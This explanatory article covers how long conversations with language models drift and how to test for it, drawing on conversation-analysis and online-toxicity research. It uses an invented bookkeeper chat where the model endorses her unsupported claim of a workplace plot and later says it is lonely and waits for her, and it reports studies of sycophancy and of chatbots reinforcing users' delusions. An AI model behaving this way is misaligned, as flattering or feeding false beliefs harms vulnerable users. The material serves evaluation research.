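# Where long conversations drift, and how to test language models over long dialogues

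## What conversational drift is and why it matters for testing

Conversational drift is the movement of a conversation away from where it began. Over many messages, the subject can change, the mood can darken, and one party can start to respond in ways that would have seemed out of place at the start. This happens between people and with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by predicting how a given text continues. Developers and outside evaluators test the models before and after release, often with one question and one answer at a time, but some risks take longer to appear. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), for example, announces safety updates for cases where risk emerges over time.

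### How a model works over many turns

A turn is one message by one party, so a conversation of 60 turns holds 30 user messages and 30 replies. (Some researchers use the word for a message together with its reply, which halves the count.)

In the basic setup, a model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the software around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one. When a user sends a second message, the model receives the first message, its own first reply and the new message as one text, and continues it. By turn 60, the input holds 59 earlier messages. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same accumulation, up to a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for most of the company's current models. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions,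 usually sits at the top and makes up a smaller share of the text as the chat grows. Near the limit, some chat services drop the oldest messages, while others replace the early part of the conversation with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

A model's own replies become part of the material that shapes its later ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call the harmful form of this "context pollution". In one of their examples, a user asks for code that applies one method of data analysis and later asks for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug, but it wrote a correct program when its earlier code was removed from the input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates the effect by inserting wrong answers into the history. The more wrong answers the history contained,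 the less accurate the model's hundredth answer became.

Accumulated text can lead to drift, but the history matters less for many ordinary requests. Huang and colleagues also found that 36.4% of later user messages in real multi-turn chats were self-contained, and that reply quality often held up when one-sentence summaries replaced the model's earlier answers.

### Four kinds of movement in one conversation

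In an invented conversation of 60 turns, a bookkeeper asks a model on a Sunday evening for a spreadsheet formula that flags unpaid invoices. They work on the sheet for 18 turns, and at turn 8 the model points out that she has put the due dates in the wrong column. At turn 19 she mentions that she is working at the weekend because a colleague has left, and the talk moves to her workload and then to the office. At turn 33 she writes that she knows nobody in the town and has not spoken to anyone since Friday. At turn 41 she says that her colleagues have agreed among themselves to shut her out, and at turn 42 the model agrees. From turn 47 she asks whether the model notices when she is gone and whether anything is there once the chat closes. At turn 60 the model replies that it has been lonely too and that it waits for her.

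*Topic drift* is the gradual movement of a conversation away from its original subject, here from invoices to the office, to solitude and to the inner life of a machine. It can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. *Escalation* is a rise in hostility, emotional intensity or extremity within one conversation, here from tiredness at turn 19 to suspicion at turn 41. Either can happen without the other, as when two people quarrel more and more bitterly over a single invoice or talk calmly about ten subjects in a row.

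*Behavioural drift* is a change in how a model responds over the course of a conversation. Identifying it requires a baseline, which can be the model's responses at the start or its response to the same message in a fresh conversation. The model corrected the bookkeeper at turn 8 and endorsed her unsupported accusation at turn 42. A tester can check whether this is drift by putting the accusation into a new chat. If the model asks what makes her think so, the earlier turns caused the change. If it agrees there too, it has a fault other than drift.

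*Persona drift* is behavioural drift in which a model departs from the character its developer trained it to keep or a user told it to keep. The reply at turn 60 is an example, whereas the bug in the data-analysis code is behavioural drift with no change of character. Researchers differ over which character counts as the starting point. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines the term as progressive divergence from an assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. If a model told to play an angry customer slides back into polite helpfulness, it has drifted under the first definition, but under the second it has returned to its starting point.

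### Where the user goes, how the model changes, and how each pushes the other

Accounts of a conversation that went wrong tend to mix three questions. The first is where the user takes the conversation. The bookkeeper, for example, took hers from invoices to loneliness. Logs can show how often people follow such a path, meaning the sequence of topics, requests and user states that a conversation passes through. The second question is how the model changes, given the messages it receives. The third is how the user and the model influence each other, such as whether the bookkeeper would have gone on believing in a plot if the model had asked for evidence at turn 42.

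A change in the user's messages can easily be mistaken for a change in the model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of three openly available models that separates the default assistant character from others, and tracks the models' position along it during simulated conversations. The content of the latest user message predicted the position of the next reply well (53% to 77% of the variance) but predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous reply (10%). On this evidence, the model may be far from its default at turn 60 mainly because of what the bookkeeper asked at turn 59, and less because of any cumulative effect of earlier turns. The earlier turns still matter, partly because they lead people to write messages that few would open a chat with.

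Mutual influence is harder to measure. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the logs of 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. They used a language model to label each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model with four paths of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each party on its own later messages. Along each path, a delusional message raises the log-odds that a later message from the influenced party is also delusional. The increase is proportional to βe^(−λk), where β is the strength of the influence, λ is its rate of decay, and k is the number of turns the influenced party has taken since.

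For the user's influence on the chatbot, β was 5.68 and the half-life was about half a turn. For the chatbot's influence on the user, β was only 1.25, but the half-life was 0.81 turns, so after about two turns the chatbot's influence was the larger of the two. The chatbot's influence on itself had a half-life of 2.5 turns. Averaged over the logs, it was the largest of the four influences, nearly tripling the odds of another delusional message. Removing the path from chatbot to user made the statistical model fit the logs clearly worse, which is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo their users.

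These are dependencies over time, and a cause outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could produce some of them. The sample is also small and far from typical, since the participants came from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots and from contacts in the media. *PRISM-X* (2026) nevertheless reports that people and models influenced each other in other conversations. When a user simulator (a model that writes the user's messages in a test) took the person's place, the simulated user's influence on the model was negative.

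### What short tests and single-topic tests miss

The bookkeeper's model might do well on single-turn tests of turn 1 and of turn 41 by itself. Experiments that hold the task constant show how much the earlier turns can matter. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, which averaged 90% when they got each task in one message and 65% when they got the same tasks in pieces over several. The models tended to commit to an answer early and then rely on it even after it had proved wrong. These models date from early 2025 or before, but a newer benchmark, *TurnFlow* (2026), has a similar result. It took conversations in which models consistently failed and merged all the user's facts, constraints and requests into a single prompt, which eliminated a substantial share of the failures.

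The same holds for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user pressed eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for agreement. Of the sycophantic failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. An even spread across the five replies would already put 80% there, and the scenarios were built to sustain pressure. Still, a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed nearly all of these failures.

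A long test can miss drift if it stays on the wrong subject. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like talk and in discussions of AI self-awareness. A model could therefore show no drift in sixty turns about spreadsheets and later tell a lonely user that it has been waiting for her. Some models also drift during technical work. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long sessions in which models write software over many steps. The amount varied widely across 23 models, and compaction did not reliably reset it.

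Changes of subject can also cause failures on their own. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested nine models, all small or now old, in conversations that began with an instruction to answer in at most five sentences, moved on to unrelated topics, and ended with a request that invited a long answer. The models kept to the limit in 39.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% when the instruction and the request were in the same message. A test that stayed on one topic would not have shown whether the models still followed the instruction after the subject changed.

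### What a test is for

The weight given to the bookkeeper's conversation should depend on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know how often a failure will occur in use needs a sample in which conversations like hers are only as common as they are among real users. Such conversations are rare, since most logged chats are very short.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, picked random points in real ChatGPT conversations and kept each conversation up to and including the user's message at that point (the prefix). An OpenAI model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. Among failures whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble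 before. Because the method generates only one reply, it cannot show how the bookkeeper would have responded to a more sceptical reply at turn 42. The researchers acknowledge this limit, though simulating further turns did not improve their estimates in early trials.

Finding the worst failures takes a different method, red teaming, in which a group searches for failures on purpose. A red team might start from turn 33 of the bookkeeper's chat and try one continuation after another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the method's main advantage over fixed benchmarks is that testers can adapt to the system they are testing. A failure found this way is an "existence proof", in the phrase of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), and *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a single credible, severe failure can justify a fix even if nobody knows how common it is. A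 search that finds nothing shows only that one team, with its own skill and budget, found no failures in the continuations it tried, and others could still produce one.

Comparing models requires equal conditions. Pulipaka and colleagues keep their 500 scenarios, their simulator and their judge fixed and change only the model under test. Even so, the simulated user reacts to what each model writes, so two models that answer differently at turn 2 are in different conversations by turn 4. But rankings can stay similar even when the test material differs greatly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) scored models on single replies to ordinary public chats. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the order almost matched that of Petri, a tool from Anthropic that stages multi-turn conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour (the rank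 correlation was 0.97). The agreement may mean that everyday chats contain information about rare, severe failures, or that common faults also drive Petri's scores. Sheahan and Carroll do not claim to know which. In either case, a model's rank does not show how often it fails.

Once the purpose is settled, a tester has to choose which conversation paths to include. That takes some knowledge of how human conversations move, what people's long chats with models look like, and which of those chats shift a model's behaviour. The tester then decides whether a person, a recording or a simulator will play the user. The test also needs a design that shows whether a failure at turn 60 comes from the length of the conversation or from what the user has just asked. Finally, the tester needs a way to score long transcripts and report the result without claiming more than the chosen paths can support.

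## How topics change over a long human conversation

Two people who talk for an hour usually cover many subjects, but they seldom finish one and then announce the next. Harvey Sacks was a founder of conversation analysis, which studies everyday talk through detailed transcripts of recordings. He said in a lecture that "the best way to move from topic to topic" is a stepwise move (quoted in Yang, 2019, *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*). In a *stepwise transition*, the speaker links the new subject to what the two have just been discussing, so the talk shifts while each turn still follows from the last. An abrupt transition moves to a subject that has no connection with the old one.

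### Moving by small steps

Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening Up Closings*, named one form of topic change *topic shading*. The speaker does nothing to end the old topic and follows the last thing said with a related remark that has a slightly different focus.

Schegloff and Sacks also explain why people wait before raising a subject. The first topic gains special importance, and the other person may take it as the reason for the conversation. Speakers who want to avoid that wait until the matter follows naturally from something the other person says, which may never happen. A student newspaper once reported that nobody complained at a meeting where engineering students could bring their complaints to the dean. One student explained that "the conversation never got around to that".

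The topic can also change when a conversation could end. When one person says only "well" or "OK", the other can either wrap up or raise something not yet mentioned, and the conversation may then continue at length. In one 85-page transcript of two people talking, the first possible ending came on page 20.

Jefferson (1984), in *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters*, studied a case in which an abrupt change would be awkward. One person has described a trouble, and the other would like to talk about having had a good time. Yang summarises the route that Jefferson found in five steps:

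1. The person with the trouble sums it up.
2. The same person moves to a side matter.
3. The listener takes up the side matter, which makes it the topic for the moment.
4. The listener makes a remark that connects to the side matter but can also lead elsewhere.
5. The talk arrives at the good time.

Suppose the bookkeeper telephones a friend on Sunday evening instead of writing to a chatbot. At turn 1 she says she has worked all weekend, that this will go on until the firm hires someone, and that she has been out only once, to the bakery by the station. At turn 2 the friend asks whether that is the bakery with the long queue. At turn 3 the bookkeeper says it is, and that the rolls were still warm. At turn 4 the friend says she had warm rolls every morning in Portugal. At turn 5 the bookkeeper asks when she was there, and at turn 6 the friend describes her holiday. The conversation has moved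 from overwork to a holiday in six turns without either of them closing a topic.

In an abrupt version, the bookkeeper complains about her weekend at turn 1, the friend says "how awful" at turn 2, and the bookkeeper says "yes" at turn 3. After a pause, the friend says, "Anyway, did I tell you we went to Portugal?" Turns 2 and 3 added nothing to the old topic, so it had run out. The friend marks the break with "Anyway" and uses the question to ask the bookkeeper to accept the new subject.

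Abrupt topic changes typically occur at the opening of a conversation, as a possible ending approaches, and after a topic has shut down, according to *Topic*, an encyclopedia entry by Olguín (2026). They also tend to follow disagreement or a listener's inattention. After a lull, speakers sometimes revive the old topic instead of starting a new one.

Yang found Jefferson's steps in ordinary telephone calls that were not about troubles. In one, a mother and daughter went from a hailstorm to late flowers, then to roses that needed manure, then to the man who would mix the manure when he came home, and finally to the nuisance of getting up early to travel. Conversation analysts widely regard stepwise transitions as the most common kind, but that judgement is based more on close reading than on counting. Yang points out that they are hard to collect because they stretch over long passages and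 have no clear beginning or end.

They are also hard to detect automatically. Software that compared each message with the one before it would find little change in the bakery conversation, since each turn is closely related to the last. It would have to compare turn 6 with turn 1 to show how far the topic had moved.

A new topic does not always mean a new activity. Schegloff (1990), in *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of “Coherence” in Talk-in-Interaction*, analyses a call in which a teenager asks a boy to lend her his BB gun. He asks which gun she means and why she wants it, and they go on to discuss a pantomime for her drama class. The subject changes several times while the request stays open, and he agrees about 80 lines of transcript after she made it. Similarly, a chatbot user who asks for a formula and then complains about her manager may still be waiting for the formula.

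### Counting transitions in telephone calls

In *Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation*, Riou (2017) marked 212 topic transitions in 90 minutes of talk between friends or relatives, about one every 25 seconds. Speakers often combined signals of a transition, such as a question, an opening word like "so", and a wider pitch range. A second coder, who did not know which signals Riou was studying, went through a third of the material and largely agreed about where the transitions fell. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement.

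Soni, Spillane and colleagues (2022) worked on a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue*. They drew 215 calls at random from Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations between Americans who did not know each other. Callers chose a subject from a list of about 70 but could leave it at any time. The sampled calls ran from 33 to 242 turns and averaged 96. Two annotators marked each point where one speaker introduced a new topic and the other went along with it. Soni and colleagues checked the annotators' agreement on only five calls, where kappa was 0.64.

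Most calls had between five and thirteen topic transitions, and longer calls tended to have more (the correlation was 0.74). A topic lasted 12 turns on average, so a 60-turn conversation would cover about five topics at that rate.

Soni and colleagues also concluded that one speaker usually leads. In about 62% of the calls, one person started at least two more transitions than the other. But if a coin toss decided who made each transition, calls with five to thirteen transitions would show a gap that large about 60% of the time. The stronger evidence is that a few calls had a gap of 12 or even 16, which would rarely happen by chance, and that their statistical test rejected an equal split. Some calls clearly had a leader, but the study does not establish that most did.

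The researchers numbered the topics in each call by order of appearance and found no reliable tendency for later topics to run longer or shorter than earlier ones.

### Which subjects come early and which come late

*Dynamics of topic exploration in conversation* (Schmidt, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) examined the topics discussed in 200 video calls from CANDOR, a public collection in which pairs of English-speaking strangers in the United States talked for at least 25 minutes. The organisers set no topic and told participants to imagine that they were getting to know each other at a social event. The 200 calls averaged 32.5 minutes and 357 turns, not counting short acknowledgements such as "yeah".

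The researchers recruited 1,850 people online to mark the topic changes. Each person read one transcript, laid out like text messages, then clicked wherever a new topic began and typed a few words to name it. After the researchers removed people who marked very few or very many changes, 1,505 annotators remained, with 3 to 11 for each call.

To compare calls, the researchers had to put thousands of free-text labels into shared categories. They used a language model to turn each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then sorted the labels into 50 clusters, which the researchers grouped by hand into ten themes, such as work, school and relationships. They also rescaled every call to run from 0% to 100%, so that the midpoint of a short call lined up with the midpoint of a long one.

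Across 200 calls, people tended to talk about work and where they lived relatively early, and about news, politics and relationships later. School, entertainment and personal preferences came up throughout. The order could differ in any single call.

#### Transition probabilities

The next step was to test whether one topic makes another more likely to come next. The transition probability from topic *i* to topic *j* is the number of moves from *i* to *j* divided by the total number of moves out of *i*. A *transition matrix* lists these probabilities for every pair of topics. If the current topic had no effect on the next one, each row would match the base rates (how common each topic is overall).

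Some difference from the base rates will arise by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers shuffled the order of topics within each call 1,000 times. The real matrices differed from the base rates significantly more than the shuffled ones did (p < .001), both for the 50 clusters and for the ten themes.

The order of topics is therefore not random, though the test does not show that the next topic can be predicted well. The test also cannot distinguish between two possible explanations, because shuffling removes both kinds of order. One topic may prompt another, as when talk of work leads to talk of money, or some topics may belong to the start of a call and others to the end.

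#### Entropy

Schmidt and colleagues also measured how much the calls differed from one another at each point. At a given moment *t*, let *p*ᵢ(*t*) be the share of the 200 calls that are on topic *i*. The *topic entropy* is then

H(t) = −Σ pᵢ(t) log pᵢ(t)

Entropy is zero when every call is on the same topic and highest when the calls are spread evenly over all the topics. It began below 1, because nearly everyone was exchanging greetings, and passed 3 within the first 5% of the call. In a call of average length, 5% is about a minute and a half, or 18 turns. Entropy then stayed level until the last 5%, when it fell as people said goodbye.

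Each pair kept changing the subject, but the curve is level because the calls as a group were no more varied at 80% than at 20%. In *Personality Differences Drive Conversational Dynamics*, a study of 1,655 conversations between strangers, Fischer and Ram (2024) instead use topic entropy to measure the spread of subjects within a single conversation. Two entropy figures are comparable only if they measure the same kind of spread.

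#### From the general to the particular

Schmidt and colleagues expected people to open a topic with something general, such as liking the outdoors, and move on to details that few other pairs of speakers would mention, such as a particular bird on a particular shore. To test this, they compared the embeddings of utterances from different calls, matched by topic and by how far that topic had progressed. Similarity was high at the start of a topic, fell as the topic went on and rose again towards its end. It followed the same curve over whole calls.

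Schmidt and colleagues describe this as a nested structure, in which speakers return to more general subjects with each new topic and then become specific again. They suggest that strangers search for common ground much as animals forage for food, by trying likely places first. They did not test this interpretation directly.

### More than random drift?

A simpler explanation for much of this might be random drift. Each remark could move the conversation a small step in any direction, and annotators would add a new label whenever it had moved far enough from the old one. The topics would then be a product of the labelling.

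Schmidt and colleagues argue that meaning changes sharply at the marked boundaries. They compared the ten utterances before a given point with the ten after it, and found significantly lower similarity across a boundary than within a topic. With 15 or 20 utterances on each side, the difference was no longer significant, so the evidence for sharp boundaries comes from a single window size. They think longer stretches often include a second topic change, which is plausible because a typical annotator marked about 20 changes in a call, or one every 18 turns.

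Their other argument is that the transition probabilities differ from the base rates. This rules out speakers who choose each topic without regard to the last one. It is weaker evidence against random drift in small steps, because drift would also make neighbouring subjects, such as food and restaurants, follow each other more often than the base rates imply. The rise in similarity at the end of topics is harder to explain by drift. Pairs that drift at random should keep moving apart, and topics, unlike calls, don't end with farewells that make the speakers sound alike.

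The annotators' agreement was weak. For each pair of annotators who read the same transcript, Schmidt and colleagues divided the number of changes both had marked by the number at least one had marked (the Jaccard coefficient), counting marks up to five turns apart as the same. The average was 0.293, which corresponds to about nine matches if each annotator marks 20 changes. Schmidt and colleagues see this as meaningful consensus, but they give no figure for chance agreement. By a rough calculation, random placement would yield between 0.2 and 0.3 with marks this frequent and a tolerance of five turns.

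Even careful annotators may disagree about where a topic changes. Schegloff had argued decades earlier that shading makes it unclear what a stretch of talk is about, even when each sentence in it is clear. In the bakery conversation, one reader might mark the change at the bakery, another at Portugal, and a third at both. This ambiguity also affects the counts. Riou's coding gives a transition every 25 seconds, while a typical annotator of the video calls marked one about every 90 seconds. The speakers differed, since Riou's were friends or relatives, and Riou also used a broader rule that counted moves to a new aspect of the same subject.

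### Why the two studies differ on timing

Soni and colleagues found no pattern over time in how many turns each topic lasted, but they did not label what the topics were about. Their result does not conflict with the several patterns Schmidt and colleagues found, because topics could stay equally long throughout a call while their subjects followed a regular order.

The recordings also differ in whether speakers were assigned a subject, which could hide such an order. Each Switchboard call began from an assigned subject, so one pair started with fishing and another with recycling. Konigari, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Topic Shift Detection for Mixed Initiative Response*, measured how closely speakers kept to the subject in 74 of these calls, each about ten minutes long. They classed 30.4% of utterances as on the main topic, 45.2% as on subtopics of it and 24.4% as off-topic. Annotators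 chose the subtopic label when in doubt, so the true off-topic share may be higher. In a call about fishing, for example, the speakers discovered that they both came from west Texas and talked about that instead. About three-quarters of the talk still stayed near the assigned subject, which left less room for the usual order in which strangers introduce themselves. The video calls ran three times as long and had no assigned subject.

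### Friends spread out, strangers converge

Both collections contain only conversations between strangers. *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge in conversation* (Speer, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 pairs of friends with 30 pairs of strangers. Each pair took turns talking, with prompts meant to build intimacy, while scanners recorded both people's brain activity. Over the conversation, strangers became more alike in their brain activity and language, while friends became less alike in both and covered more diverse topics.

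This may seem to contradict Schmidt and colleagues, whose strangers dispersed. But Speer and colleagues compared the two partners with each other, while Schmidt and colleagues compared each pair with other pairs. Two strangers who discover that they both keep bees may sound more and more alike, while their conversation becomes less and less like anyone else's. (When two language models talk, convergence often means something different again, namely that separate conversations end up in the same place.)

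Strangers also enjoyed a conversation more when it resembled the exploratory talk of friends. It is unclear which causes which, since people who are enjoying themselves may range more widely. The study was also small, with 30 pairs in each group, and its prompts and fixed turns made the conversations more controlled than an open call.

### What a tester can use

The most useful lesson for writing long test conversations is that a simulated user should usually move to a new subject from something in the model's last reply. Abrupt jumps belong mainly after a lull or near a possible ending. A test made of unrelated questions is useful for measuring how a model handles interruptions, but it won't show whether the model detects a gradual shift, such as when a user who began by discussing invoices comes to express despair.

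People hold some subjects back until the conversation gives them an opening, and strangers tend to leave politics and relationships until later. The bookkeeper first mentioned at turn 33 that she had spoken to nobody since Friday. A simulated user could have a concern that it raises only when a reply gives it an opening. In some runs the concern would never come up, and the tester should record that, because the model may have prevented it by repeatedly steering back to the spreadsheet.

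A transition matrix can generate realistic topic sequences for tests if it accounts for timing. A single matrix for the whole conversation doesn't reflect how far the conversation has run, so it could place an introduction in the middle. Testers should also record whether the user or the model starts each change of topic. If the simulated user starts all of them, the test can't show where the model would have led the conversation.

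The particular values apply much less well to other conversations. The people in the video calls were mostly white and all lived in the United States, and Schmidt and colleagues warn that other cultures and closer relationships may produce different patterns. The topics also reflect when the calls took place, since COVID-19 was one of the ten themes. Work and home towns probably came early because both people had a job and a home to ask about, and because the organisers had told them to get acquainted. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has no reason to begin that way, and the chatbot has no home town to talk about. Each call also took place in one sitting, whereas a user can return to a chat the next day.

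## Whether long online discussions turn hostile

Many people believe that online arguments get nastier the longer they last. In the 1990s the American lawyer Mike Godwin turned the idea into a joking "law": if an online discussion runs long enough, someone is almost sure to bring up Hitler or the Nazis.

The belief that long online discussions turn hostile combines two claims. The first is that long discussions are more hostile than short ones. The second is that, within a single discussion, later comments are more hostile than earlier ones. There is good evidence for the first claim on most platforms, but only weak evidence for the second as a general rule.

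### Half a billion comments

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) reported the largest test in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*. They gathered about 500 million comments, posted over 34 years on Facebook, Gab, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter, Usenet, Voat and YouTube, and divided them into 25 datasets, which they analysed separately. Most datasets cover one topic on one platform, such as vaccines on YouTube. A thread is an original post and the comments that follow it, so each comment is one turn.

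Avalle and colleagues measured hostility with Perspective, a Google classifier that gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Google defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6. The toxic share was below 10% in most datasets, but ranged from 1% for science on Reddit to 19% for news and politics on Voat, a site with few restrictions.

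The researchers first grouped threads by number of comments. In almost every dataset, longer threads had a larger share of toxic comments. The share fell with length only in political discussions on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When the researchers shuffled the toxic labels at random among the comments, the increase almost always disappeared. Threads that stayed open for more days were generally no more toxic.

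They then cut each long thread into about twenty equal stretches, worked out the toxic share in each stretch, and averaged the results over all the threads in a dataset. The share barely changed, with a median slope across the 25 datasets of 0.002, or a rise of 0.2 percentage points from the start of a thread to its end. The largest rise in any dataset was 1.5 points and the largest fall was 1.2.

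Studying only long threads could miss cases where toxic comments end a discussion early. Avalle and colleagues therefore also looked at threads of 6 to 20 comments and found that the last three comments were not significantly more toxic than the first three.

### How both findings can hold

Imagine 1,000 threads. Of these, 900 have 10 comments each and are 5% toxic throughout. The other 100 have 100 comments each and are 12% toxic throughout.

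| | Around comment 5 | Around comment 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 short threads | 5% | ended |
| 100 long threads | 12% | 12% |
| Average of threads still running | 5.7% | 12% |

Early on, the average is (900 × 5% + 100 × 12%) / 1,000 = 5.7%. By comment 50, the short threads have ended and the average is 12%. A plot of average toxicity against comment number would show it more than double, although no thread had changed. Following only the long threads gives 12% at both points. Survival curves, covered later under scoring, are one way to deal with conversations that end early.

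A flat average can also hide large changes in individual threads. If half of the long threads went from 6% to 18% and the other half from 18% to 6%, the average would be 12% at the start and the end. So the results of Avalle and colleagues are evidence against a general tendency for threads to get worse, but some threads may still get much worse.

### Controversy and bursts of activity

If threads don't usually become more toxic as they grow, long threads must differ from short ones in some other way. Avalle and colleagues suggest that controversial subjects attract both more comments and more hostile ones.

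In four datasets from Facebook, Twitter and Gab, the researchers could estimate some users' political leaning, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), from the news outlets those users engaged with. They measured controversy in a thread as the standard deviation of these leanings across its comments. This measure is 0 if all the comments come from users with the same leaning, and 1 if half come from users at −1 and half from users at +1.

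Controversy rose with thread length in all four datasets, much as toxicity did. That fits the explanation but does not establish it, because any two things that increase with length will be correlated. A stronger test would compare threads of equal length that differ in controversy. The researchers also measured disagreement by the spread between positive and negative comments. This spread rose with toxicity on Facebook and Twitter but fell as toxicity rose on Gab.

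Their other explanation is bursts of activity. They identified the busiest phase of each thread's first 24 hours and compared it with the phases just before and after. In all but one of the datasets they tested, comments were more toxic at the peak than before it. In political threads on Voat, for example, the median share of toxic comments was 15% before the peak, 19.6% at the peak and 20% after it.

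Hostility can therefore rise within a thread, and in most datasets it stayed somewhat higher after the peak than before it. This is hard to reconcile with a flat average across positions. One likely explanation is that peaks come at different points in different threads, so averaging by position blurs them. The quiet phase before a peak may also be short or missing, and would then have little effect on the average for a whole thread.

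### What the classifier misses

Perspective has trouble with context, including allusions, in-jokes and the relationship between the speakers. Avalle and colleagues got similar results with a threshold of 0.5 and with two other classifiers, so the findings don't depend on one tool or threshold, though the classifiers may make the same mistakes.

People also disagree about what is toxic. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021), three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets. Their agreement was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perspective matched the majority label for 82% of the tweets held back for testing, and for 91% of those on which all three agreed.

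Subtle hostility is even harder to detect. On GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, it often takes the form of condescension or passive aggression. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) gave a large language model 202 GitHub conversations that people had judged toxic, and it missed half of them. If the participants in a thread gradually went from friendly to coldly polite, an automatic score might not change.

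### Testing Godwin's law

The American broadcaster WGBH reported in *Study Shows People Still Love Inappropriately Referencing Nazis Online* (2016) that a blogger called CuriousGnu had analysed 4.6 million Reddit comments. Of the conversations with at least 1,000 comments, 78% mentioned Nazis or Hitler.

That figure is weaker support for Godwin than it sounds, because it could arise even if conversations don't deteriorate. If each comment has the same small chance *p* of containing the word, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* comments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 1,000, this reaches 78% when *p* is only 0.15%, or one comment in about 660.

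Fariello, Jemielniak and Sulkowski (2021), in *Does Godwin's law (rule of Nazi analogies) apply in observable reality?*, studied 199 million posts from the 12 busiest Reddit communities of 2018. They measured each post's *depth*, the number of earlier posts in the chain of replies leading to it. At each depth, they calculated the share of posts in chains where someone had already written "Nazi" or "Hitler". The share rose at first and then fell in the deepest chains.

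Once a chain contains the word, it contains it at every later depth, so the share can fall only because the mix of surviving chains has changed. The fall therefore doesn't show that people calmed down. This is the same effect as in the example of the 1,000 threads, except that here it pushes the trend down. The rate of new mentions also fell beyond a depth of about 40, but that figure too compares different sets of surviving chains.

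Fariello and colleagues also tested the popular belief that a Hitler comparison ends a discussion. Posts that introduced the word "Hitler" had more replies below them than other posts. The names of politicians and parties showed the same pattern, so these words may just be common in arguments that would have been long anyway.

### Threads that do break down

Some discussions do deteriorate. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) compared 202 toxic threads with 696 non-toxic ones from the same projects. The toxic threads had a median of 11 comments, against 6 for the others. The first toxic comment was typically around the sixth in the thread. It came within the first ten comments in 71% of the toxic threads, and within an hour of the previous comment in 52%.

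The way Imran and colleagues chose the threads affects these figures. Most of the toxic threads came from a collection of threads that moderators had locked as too heated, off-topic or spam, so the sample favours conflicts serious enough for moderators to step in. The researchers also removed threads from that collection that were toxic from the first comment, so toxicity typically starts later in the sample than it would have if they had kept them.

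A much broader sample showed a weaker link with length. Rahman and colleagues examined 124,757 conversations from 340 GitHub projects and classed 946 of them, or 0.76%, as toxic. A small language model first labelled the conversations, then people checked the cases a second program flagged as doubtful. Toxic conversations had a median of 4 comments, compared with 3 for the rest. This gap may overstate the effect of length, since a longer conversation has more chances to contain the one hostile remark that gets it labelled toxic.

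The same problem affects *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues, 2021), a study of 85,389 Twitter conversations. Conversations with at least one toxic tweet averaged 5.19 tweets and the others averaged 2.37, although the median was 2 in both groups. The researchers acknowledge that longer conversations may simply offer more opportunities for toxicity. Among conversations with some toxicity, however, longer ones had a smaller share of toxic tweets. That is partly arithmetic too, because one toxic tweet makes up half of a two-tweet conversation and a tenth of a ten-tweet one.

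#### One toxic reply leads to another

Saveski and colleagues studied who replies to whom in 1.18 million Twitter conversations about American news and politics. Larger and deeper conversations had a higher share of toxic tweets. In the news conversations, a toxic tweet drew a toxic reply 30% of the time, compared with 18% for a non-toxic tweet.

This need not make conversations steadily more hostile. If each reply depends only on the tweet it answers, the toxic share *p* settles where *p* = 0.30*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*), which gives about 20%. After a toxic tweet, the chance of toxicity is 30% for the next reply, 21.6% for the one after that and 20.6% for the third, so the effect of a single insult has almost gone after three replies. In real arguments, replies may also depend on earlier tweets, and the effect may last longer.

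#### A counterexample

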